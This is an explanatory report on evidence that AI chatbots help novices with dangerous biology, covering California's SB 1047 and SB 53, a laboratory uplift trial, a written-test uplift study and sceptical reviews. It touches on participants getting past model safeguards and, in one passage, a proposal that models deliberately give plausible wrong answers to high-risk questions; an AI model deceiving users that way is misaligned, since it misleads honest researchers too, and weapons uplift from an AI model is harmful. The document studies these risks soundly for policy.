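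People who commented on the draft raised a problem similar to Lofgren's, describing an immature market for outside evaluations, a lack of testing standards and a weak "broader measurement science". The working group nevertheless recommended more outside assessment, arguing that developers alone could not fully understand the risks. To support its case for disclosure, it cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed its own research on smoking and cancer. This argument concerns companies withholding what they know, and it would hold even if AI proved less dangerous than people fear.

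### How "unclear" disappeared

The working group described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as "unclear but growing". The sponsors of SB 53 quoted those words in their letter of support. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025), written for the committee's July hearing, quotes Wiener's statement that the group's report emphasised "growing evidence for risk of severe harm". The bill's findings also refer to growing evidence without calling it unclear.

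The findings in the California Legislature's *SB 1047* had been more tentative. In them, the legislature warned that, without proper human control, future development of AI "may also have the potential" to help create weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons. In a year, it went from warning of a possible future threat to claiming growing evidence of a catastrophic one. The companies' statements justify some of that change, but the missing word mattered because evidence can grow and still leave it unclear whether a model would help a real attacker.

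### How the July analysis used the tests

Bennett acknowledges that critics consider the evidence too limited to justify regulation. He quotes the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts, which says that acting early on limited evidence might prove unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared.

The committee's section on biological weapons nevertheless relies on the MIT classroom exercise from 2023. Its claim that AI could "at least in theory" help untrained people create deadly weapons is suitably cautious. But it also says the chatbots generated detailed protocols, whereas Soice and colleagues reported that the chatbots had pointed students to protocols already published. The section does not mention that the exercise had no control group, or that RAND and OpenAI had since run studies with control groups. It also leaves out the VCT,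 which was three months old and would have been much better evidence of what current models knew.

On chemical weapons, the committee cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had generated designs for 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The experiment did not test whether anyone could make them. The system was also a specialised tool of the kind Newsom had mentioned in his veto, whereas SB 53 covers developers of very large general models. The experiment therefore supports Newsom's objection to SB 1047 more than it supports the scope of the new bill. President Biden's executive order had dealt with specialised systems through a lower computing threshold for biological models.

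The committee also tried to answer the working group's question about marginal risk. It wrote that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide a user in making "a previously unknown pathogen". It cited no test for this claim. More than a year later, Anthropic still placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. The committee's evidence could have supported a more modest claim, that models were getting better at explaining known methods.

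The committee used the Google and OpenAI statements more persuasively, without treating them as proof that the models were dangerous. It noticed that both companies described their results in terms of thresholds, while SB 53 mostly required information about testing procedures and safeguards. Wiener agreed to amendments requiring developers to publish the thresholds they use, how they check whether a model has reached one, and what they will do if it has. A developer would also have to tell the Attorney General when a model reached a threshold for the first time.

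This argument depends only on the fact that companies use thresholds to make important decisions. Even if OpenAI was wrong about novices, it would still be useful for the public to know where the company had set its threshold.

The committee expected outside experts to test models against the same thresholds and verify the developers' reports, which was probably too optimistic. They can do this when the threshold is a numerical score on a public benchmark. It is much harder when the threshold is a phrase such as "meaningfully help novices", or when the pass mark is secret. The bill allowed developers to redact information to protect public safety or trade secrets, as long as they explained why.

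### What SB 53 requires

The committee's July version defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Before the July amendments, the threshold had been 100 people. The harm had to come from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct and involve a "dangerous capability", of which the bill listed four: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out or assisting a cyberattack, committing serious crimes with little human involvement, and evading the control of the developer or user.

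| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations and have over $100 million in annual revenue |
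| Release of a risky model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed; the developer publishes its assessment and reasoning |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | The developer must disclose whether it can |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2030 |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour | $1 million |

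SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labour. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million applied only to a developer that knowingly created a risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The maximum for a minor, unknowing violation was $10,000.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told a second hearing on 11 September that the Assembly had substantially amended the bill since July, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The bill kept its main approach. An analysis from the California Legislature that month still includes incident reports within 15 days (24 hours for an imminent threat), whistleblower protection, and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers.

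The bill's central requirement is that a developer publish a safety protocol and, when it releases a new model, a report on its risk assessments. Bennett calls this a "light-touch" approach and says the bill prescribes no particular safety standard. The July text therefore would not stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad test result. The developer would have to disclose the result, explain its decision to release the model, and avoid making materially false or misleading statements about the risk.

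Test quality matters less under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047. If a benchmark exaggerates the danger, a developer can say so in its report and still release the model, whereas a ban based on that benchmark could keep a useful model off the market. The weakness of SB 53's approach is that a developer can also accurately report a serious risk and release the model anyway.

Business groups still objected in July. The Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that published reports could expose weaknesses to attackers. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that ordinary software can already "assist in a cyberattack". This argument about marginal risk had some merit because the July definition, unlike SB 1047, had no exception for public information. The coalition also repeated Newsom's complaint about size, citing the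 Chinese company DeepSeek as a smaller developer with highly capable models.

### Did the evidence change the outcome?

Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and by the time SB 53 reached him, he had a report from experts he had chosen. The company statements in the report were more specific than Wiener's "warning signs", and developers had since strengthened their own safeguards. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), also presents the bill as following from the veto and the working group. All this made it easier for Newsom to say that SB 53 met the standard he had set for SB 1047.

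Still, the change in duties seems the better explanation. Wiener had dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, the requirement to build in a shutdown, and the requirement that operators of large computing clusters check their customers. The working group had recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 contained all three. It also matters that Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, had helped lead the group. Its recommendations became the basis for SB 53, though it did not endorse any particular bill.

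Newsom had also criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models and for ignoring how companies use them. In July, SB 53 still applied only to developers using enormous amounts of computing power, and the committee had added a minimum revenue requirement. If those objections had been decisive, SB 53 would have had much the same problem.

Justifying a disclosure law takes less evidence than justifying a ban. The "unclear but growing" evidence of 2025 was enough to justify asking companies what they had found, and arguably the evidence of 2024 was too. Newsom never had to decide on a bill as light as SB 53 with only the 2024 evidence, or on one as demanding as SB 1047 with the 2025 evidence, so the record cannot show how much the new results, rather than the lighter duties, influenced him. But the only biology experiment the committee described in its July case for SB 53 was the MIT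 exercise, which was already more than a year old when he vetoed SB 1047.

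## The trial that put novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting procedures they had not been taught. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. California's legislators were debating SB 53 at the time, but Active Site did not publish the results until February 2026. Very few people in either group completed the main sequence of tasks, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The trial is probably the best public evidence on whether chatbots help beginners do hands-on biology, but its results are compatible with a larger effect than "no significant difference" suggests.

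### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. People with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques could not join. Although the participants were beginners in the laboratory, they were better prepared than most of the public, since about four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models before the random assignment.

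The AI group could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had both outscored most virologists on the VCT. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals were much less of a problem than in RAND's 2024 study.

The trial had five harmless tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that cannot reproduce on its own, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production made up the core sequence, which stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic code. Staff told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find a protocol themselves and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who scored the samples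 did not know which group each one came from.

The trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and free materials, and the core tasks were separate exercises, so nobody had to use the product of one in the next. A participant who passed all three core tasks had shown the relevant skills on simplified problems but had not built a virus from scratch.

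### Nine successes among 153 people

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
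| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The top row shows the main outcome, which Active Site had chosen in advance. Its interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. There were only nine successes in total, so if two more members of the AI group had finished, the risk ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's result. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The trial fairly clearly rules out 27% for these models, participants and time limits, since 4 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%. But the forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by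 2.25, which is well inside the trial's interval for that ratio.

The trial therefore showed that the forecasters had greatly overestimated how well beginners would do in general, but not that they were wrong about the relative effect of AI. The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%.

Hong and colleagues made a similar mistake in planning the trial. They chose the number of participants by assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. The actual success rate was much lower, and they calculate that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

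A very large effect is harder to reconcile with the data. A fivefold increase in success is well outside the interval, as is an effect large enough for mid-2025 chatbots to take most undergraduates through this sequence in eight weeks. Of the 77 people with the best chatbots available, 73 did not finish, which is evidence against the claim that AI had already given ordinary people a virologist's practical abilities by the summer of 2025.

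### Signs of a smaller benefit

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture. Its members finished that task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025).

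That second result is weaker than it looks. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give a p-value of about 0.05. They also did not correct for testing four tasks, reasoning that each task measures a distinct skill. With the correction OpenAI used in its GPT-4 study, the cell-culture result would not be statistically significant.

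After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

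The pooled estimate uses much more of the data, so it is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than a result based on nine successes. But it assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks, and the team chose this analysis only after the main one was uninformative. The two results are also easy to confuse because both intervals happen to end at 2.62, but the main result is for completing three particular tasks, while the pooled estimate is for a single typical task.

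Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports 16 of 17.) The steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because people must pass each step of a task to reach the next, so an early lead tends to carry through. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability for each of the four tasks that AI helped people get further.

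Getting further could matter for security even if few people finish, because an attacker doesn't have to stop after eight weeks. The trial can't show whether the people who were ahead in August would have finished by December or would all have got stuck at the same difficult step.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might be the easiest way for a beginner to describe a failing experiment. Still, the people who used the models most were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so more practice with chatbots might not have changed the result.

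### A fourfold gain on computers

Eight days after Active Site's paper, researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio published a result that seems to contradict it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The participants did all their work on computers.

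Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. They had up to 90 minutes for each question from the VCT and similar tests, and up to six hours for the longest written problems. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer exercises, including coding tasks of up to five hours and a virology design exercise of up to 13 hours.

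The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes with failures and is larger here than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. That is a big improvement, but the novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

On the VCT, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, compared with 22% for expert virologists. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But on the tests where both groups' conditions are known, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to 90, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from the extra time.

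The long virology exercise, which looked most like part of a real attack, was the only one that showed no gain. People with AI scored 53%, compared with 58% for people without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for AI to find. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some of the models refused to help. The result is therefore weak evidence either way about how useful AI would be to someone who had to find the paper first.

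*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post drafted with AI assistance, objects that the absolute scores were low and that only the long virology exercise was truly dual-use. The first objection is fair, but the second goes too far, because SecureBio built the VCT around methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses. The post does make a good point about safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that current protections hardly hinder misuse. If most of the questions looked like ordinary biology, the models had little reason to refuse them, so this figure is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an obviously dangerous request.

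The paper ends by demanding that developers and governments either show that released models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or put much stronger safeguards in place. The study supports the claim that AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions. Whether it also makes dangerous biology easier depends on what people can do with those answers, which Zhang and colleagues call an urgent open question.

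### Why the results differ

Both studies gave people o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once Anthropic had released it, Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap. The difference in tasks explains much more, because someone answering a written question can paste it into a chatbot and submit the reply, while someone in the laboratory has to work out what to ask, judge the answer and then carry it out by hand.

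On a written test of molecular biology techniques, which involved no lab work, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices who could use several models scored only 25%. Since novices fell well short of the best model even on written questions, it isn't surprising that the models helped them less still in the laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues also had much more data, with several hundred scored answers, though most came from the same ten people. Active Site's main comparison depended on nine successes, so its gain of about 1.4 times on laboratory tasks has a much wider margin of error and does not really contradict the gain of about 3.5 times on written questions.

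A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had more encouraging results for AI as a laboratory tutor, but the evidence is very weak. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI completed the procedure on the first attempt, compared with one person without it. If AI made no difference, a result at least that favourable to the AI group would still occur about 26% of the time.

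Unlike the trial, the pilot also had a specialist who helped anyone who got stuck, so its results do not show how far people could get with only a chatbot. In early practice runs, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The Los Alamos team recommends that later studies focus on recording how and where AI helps or misleads people, because groups this small cannot produce a reliable estimate of its effect.

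### Wrong advice or missing hand skill

One such analysis appeared on 6 November 2026. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe how a team from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the laboratory notebooks and chat logs from Active Site's trial. The team concentrated on DNA assembly, the only task on which the AI group had done worse. Before starting work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and the right method for joining them. This puzzle can be solved entirely on a computer, so a chatbot ought to be good at it.

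In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most people had the right plan but lacked the manual skill to carry it out. However, many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. SecureBio and RAND therefore classified people by what they had used in their last attempt.

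| What happened in the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method, but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a faulty plan and 17 had a sound one. In the chat logs, the models frequently gave incorrect advice. On this task, bad planning stopped more people than failing to carry out a good plan did. Practical skill still mattered, since more than half of those with a workable plan failed.

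The reanalysis puts success at the hands-on stage at "as high as 41%", or 12 of the 29 participants with a correct plan. This is best read as an upper estimate, because people who checked the chatbot's advice carefully enough to end up with the right plan were probably also more careful at the bench. If everyone with a faulty plan would have failed even with a correct one, the success rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20%. The rate for an average participant with a good plan was probably between those two figures.

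These counts also cover only the AI group. They show that chatbots left many people with a faulty plan, but not that those people would have planned better without a chatbot. The internet group did only slightly better on the task, with 14 successes among 76 people. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The reanalysis adds an estimate of how many people went on to use a mistaken plan in the lab.

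As an unusual safeguard, Scale AI suggests that models could answer high-risk questions with plausible but incorrect information, because a refusal is easy to recognise and work around. The trial seems to show, by accident, that wrong answers can derail beginners. But its participants were honest people doing harmless work, and any legitimate researcher whom a model mistook for an attacker would lose just as much time.

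### What SecureBio and RAND claim for 2026 models

Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better. They infer that a new trial might find a larger benefit from AI.

The inference is reasonable, and the counts roughly show how large the change could be. If a 2026 model had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12, and its success rate would have risen from 16% to 32%. If the people with faulty plans also had weak laboratory skills, the number of successes would have stayed close to 12. In either case, the gain would apply only to DNA assembly, and someone would still have to pass the other two core tasks.

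But the evidence for this improvement is that newer models give better answers. The 2025 trial showed that good answers on a computer do not reliably lead to success in the laboratory, and beginners with a better chatbot might fail at a later stage. Before the reanalysis came out, forecasters who had seen the trial's results expected only a small change. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030.

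As the developer of the VCT, SecureBio has an interest in the view that a model's knowledge matters and that practical skill is a lesser obstacle. It also had a connection to the trial, since Hong and colleagues thank people at SecureBio and RAND for helping to design and run it. One of those people co-wrote the reanalysis, and Hong and colleagues thank another of its co-authors for comments on their paper. This doesn't make the recoding wrong. What each participant used in their last attempt was recorded, and it is a better measure than what they ordered.

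### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sceptics of AI biorisk often argue that the real barrier to a biological weapon is tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't supply. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute this in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, which SecureBio published nine days before the reanalysis. They object that the term lumps together skills that vary enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole protocol in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills.

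Their evidence is that many people acquire those skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. So ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but students usually have teachers, protocols that already work and colleagues who can point out mistakes, all of which a lone attacker would lack.

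Active Site's trial is more useful here because its participants had no teacher, and its results partly support both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group managed it on their own. This supports SecureBio's view that people can pick up basic skills quickly. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, even with free materials and a fully equipped laboratory. The reanalysis weakens the sceptics' explanation for that failure, because many people in the AI group never reached the point of carrying out a correct plan, which would have tested their manual skill.

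The argument about tacit knowledge is partly separate from the argument about AI. If a beginner can learn cell culture from YouTube, the barrier to misuse is lower than many people assumed, but not because of AI. A new model would add to the risk mainly by helping with planning and troubleshooting. The VCT is meant to measure those skills, and SecureBio and RAND say they have improved since 2025, so SecureBio's two articles are consistent with each other. But the articles make the case for concern depend on better advice leading to better results, which nobody has yet measured with the newer models.

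### How people have used the result

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, while others said it showed only that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. These readings support different policies. If practical skill is a lasting barrier, there is less reason to restrict chatbots, but if the models were just too weak, the result becomes less reassuring as they improve. The trial alone can't show which reading is right because it tested only one generation of models.

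| Who cites the trial | Conclusion | Dates the models? | Gives an interval in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | No large effect, signs of a modest one; repeat the trial regularly | Yes | Yes, from the pooled estimate |
| METR | Risk is lower than benchmarks implied; build safeguards early anyway | Yes | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI was less useful than forecasters expected | Yes | No |
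| Rodriguez and colleagues | Wrong advice explains part of the result; newer models may help more | Yes | No |

All four keep the date of the models, which is the qualification policymakers most need. They convey the width of the interval less well. Active Site gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 straight after the success rates of 5% and 7%, so a reader would take it for the uncertainty in those numbers. But the range matches the later pooled estimate for the core tasks, and the interval for Active Site's preplanned comparison is considerably wider. Rodriguez and colleagues ask why the models "failed to uplift" novices, which assumes that there was no benefit. The trial did not establish that, and the pooled estimate suggests that a small benefit is more likely than not.

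By the Forecasting Research Institute's own count, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The institute's statement that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates therefore makes the change sound more general than it was. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change seems a sensible response to a noisy trial of models that would be out of date by 2028, the year of the forecast.

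In METR's article, a member of the trial team writes that the result suggests current AI poses less risk than most experts had inferred from benchmark results, but still advises companies to develop safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them, partly because filters improve with use. The two positions are consistent because a company can prepare a safeguard without claiming that its present model is dangerous.

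METR also proposes running a large laboratory trial about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. METR limits this advice to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, such as a hosted chatbot whose filters the company can tighten. That excludes open-weight models, so the 2025 result is a weaker argument for publishing a model's files than for offering the same model through a company's website.

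On METR's schedule, at least two more trials would have finished by early November 2026, but no published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models by then. METR thinks the main difficulty is finding people who can run such a study. The first one took a team of four more than a year. The expense isn't prohibitive, since METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it gives for the LAB-Bench question set.

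## Reviews that find the biological risk claims overstated

Several reviewers have found that the studies behind warnings about AI and biological weapons are weaker than the people citing them suggested. Their reviews appeared in a forum essay in November 2023, an academic paper in December 2024, and publications by the US National Academies and the research group Epoch AI in 2025. The reviewers mostly described the evidence available at the time correctly, but developers soon replaced the models that the evidence covered. The reviewers also reached quite different conclusions about what to do.

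### Following the citations

*Propaganda or Science* appeared on the forum LessWrong within days of President Biden's executive order. It examined the evidence behind the biology citations in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that many specialists had praised. Some citations led to background material, and some to company statements about research that outsiders couldn't read. Only two cited works dealt directly with chatbots and biological weapons. One contained no experiment, and the other was the MIT classroom exercise, which had no control group. Two of the other cited works relied on the same exercise, so there was less evidence than the number of references suggested.

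The author proposed two tests for restricting open-weight models because of biological risk. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that a lack of this information is what stops people from making weapons. For instance, the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks.

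The tracing was careful, but the essay misdescribes the policy paper it criticizes as an argument for banning powerful open models. Readers pointed to a footnote in which the paper says it does not claim that existing models are too risky. It recommends that developers assess each model and withhold it if the risks outweigh the benefits. One reader added that Kevin Esvelt, a co-author of the MIT exercise, did want developers to withhold future models. The essay's criticism applies better to his position.

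### Four studies of chatbots

Aidan Peppin of the AI company Cohere and 12 co-authors published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* in December 2024. They examined two ways AI might help an attacker: chatbots could provide information and help with planning, and specialised tools trained on biological data could help design new biological agents. For each, they asked whether there was a sound account of how the harm would happen and whether anyone had tested it properly.

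They found four studies on chatbots: the MIT exercise, RAND's study, OpenAI's GPT-4 study and a trial Anthropic mentioned in its Claude 3 report. According to their table's caption, every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk, but only OpenAI's clearly did. RAND's teams scored slightly lower with one chatbot and slightly higher with the other, and the table itself lists the statistical significance of Anthropic's "minor uplift" as unclear.

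Peppin and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet. They supported this with a similar statement by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. But the commission made that statement in January 2024, the same month RAND and OpenAI published their results, so it adds little to those two studies. Peppin and colleagues are more careful in the paper's closing pages, where they describe biological harm from AI as a future risk and say that dismissing it "would be irresponsible".

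The conclusion was soon out of date. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* was published at a conference in June 2025 with a note that the executive order was no longer in force, but its table still contained the same four studies. By then SecureBio had published the VCT, and Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Peppin and colleagues had also treated help with laboratory troubleshooting as a side issue because there were few studies of it, but it became the main subject of the debate four months after their first version.

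The forum post *how to solve ai biosecurity* uses this timing to show how fast things changed, and says that OpenAI had "reversed its own assessment" by April 2025. That overstates the change, because OpenAI's earlier study examined GPT-4 and its later warning was about newer models. Both assessments could have been correct when OpenAI made them.

### What biological tools can design

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) mainly covers specialised tools and assesses whether those available in early 2025 could do three things.

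| Task | Could AI tools do it? | The committee's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Design toxins and other simple molecules | Yes | Harm would probably be local, though some designs might evade DNA-order screening |
| Make an existing pathogen more harmful | Only in limited respects | Too little data, and the biology is too complex to model well |
| Design a new virus | No | The committee knew of no dataset suitable for training such a model |

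The last finding is now partly out of date. In August 2026, scientists from Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported in *Science* that they had used an AI model called Evo to generate hundreds of new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. According to Common Dreams, a news site, 16 of them worked in the laboratory. These viruses can't infect people, and the scientists had left viruses that threaten humans out of the model's training data. The New York Times (2026) reports that they did so without any official guidance, and that a new US policy on high-risk research generally does not prohibit designing viruses on a computer.

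*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, cites research showing that leaving data out of a model's training does not by itself prevent someone from later training the model further for harmful purposes. Still, a tool that can design a virus that infects bacteria has not been shown to design one that would spread among people, which was the committee's main concern.

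The National Academies had allowed for this kind of change by recommending an "if-then" strategy, in which officials would track new datasets and abilities, and each one would trigger a specified check. One proposed trigger was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a virus able to copy itself. Hundreds of designs produced only 16 working viruses, so the result may not count as "predictably", but it appears to meet the rest of the description. The strategy has held up better than the finding, although someone still has to judge when a trigger has been met.

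The committee also recommended that the government pay for more public biological datasets to help researchers develop medicines. It called data the leading indicator of new AI abilities, so the new datasets could make some of the triggers happen sooner.

### Why Epoch AI supported the safeguards anyway

In a June 2025 review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined the biology tests of eight developers. Question benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models already scored close to the maximum on most of the public ones. Anthropic reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk.

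One review concluded that biology tests did not provide strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still described Anthropic as "largely justified" in strengthening its safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. These conclusions are consistent, since a company can reverse a safeguard fairly easily if the danger turns out to be small.

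They also warned that even laboratory trials might not settle the question, and Active Site's trial has so far proved them right.

### Is the information already public?

The oldest argument for scepticism is that chatbots repeat what anyone can look up. One version, in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is that anyone with above-average search skills can find much or all of the relevant information. But about half the population lacks those skills, and a chatbot would help them most.

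Several replies to the 2023 essay made a similar point about convenience. In the comments on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a repost of the essay on another forum, one reader argued that small inconveniences deter people even when the information is public. Another guessed that AI might add about 20% to a risk that was already unacceptably high, which would be a serious increase even though most of the risk did not come from AI.

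The essay's author had anticipated the argument from convenience. Researchers from the MIT group had used it to defend a second experiment, in which people questioned an open-weight model about a historical pandemic virus, again without a comparison group that used only the internet. The author replaced "language models" with "Google search" in their defence and found that it supported banning search engines equally well. This shows that convenience alone can't justify a ban, since most useful technologies make some harmful things easier, though language models may still add some risk.

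Later measurements have weakened the claim that chatbots add nothing. Models do well on the VCT, which leaves out questions that a web search can answer. In Scale AI's study, the odds of a correct answer were about four times as high for novices with AI as for novices with only the internet. For written biology questions, these results meet the essay's first test. Its second test, whether lack of information is what stops attackers, remains much harder to meet.

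In a comment on the essay, one supporter of open models called "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" a losing argument, because AI was becoming useful for nearly everything. He asked whether it helped with weapons more than with other work, arguing that nobody would ban paper because weapons laboratories use notebooks. Another reader thought the question should be whether a model helps attackers more than defenders. That seems the better question for policy, but none of the uplift studies measured help to defenders.

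### Weak studies on both sides

The reviewers were right to complain about missing control groups. The essay makes the sharper point that an experiment without one can be at most mildly reassuring, and only if participants find nothing useful. Anything the MIT students did find would have counted against chatbots, even if a search engine could have found it faster.

Peppin and colleagues were less strict with reassuring results. They criticised the literature for its small samples, then relied on the small studies by RAND and OpenAI to conclude that chatbots did not meaningfully raise the risk. Those studies could have missed a moderate effect, so the evidence supported only the weaker conclusion that nobody had shown an increase.

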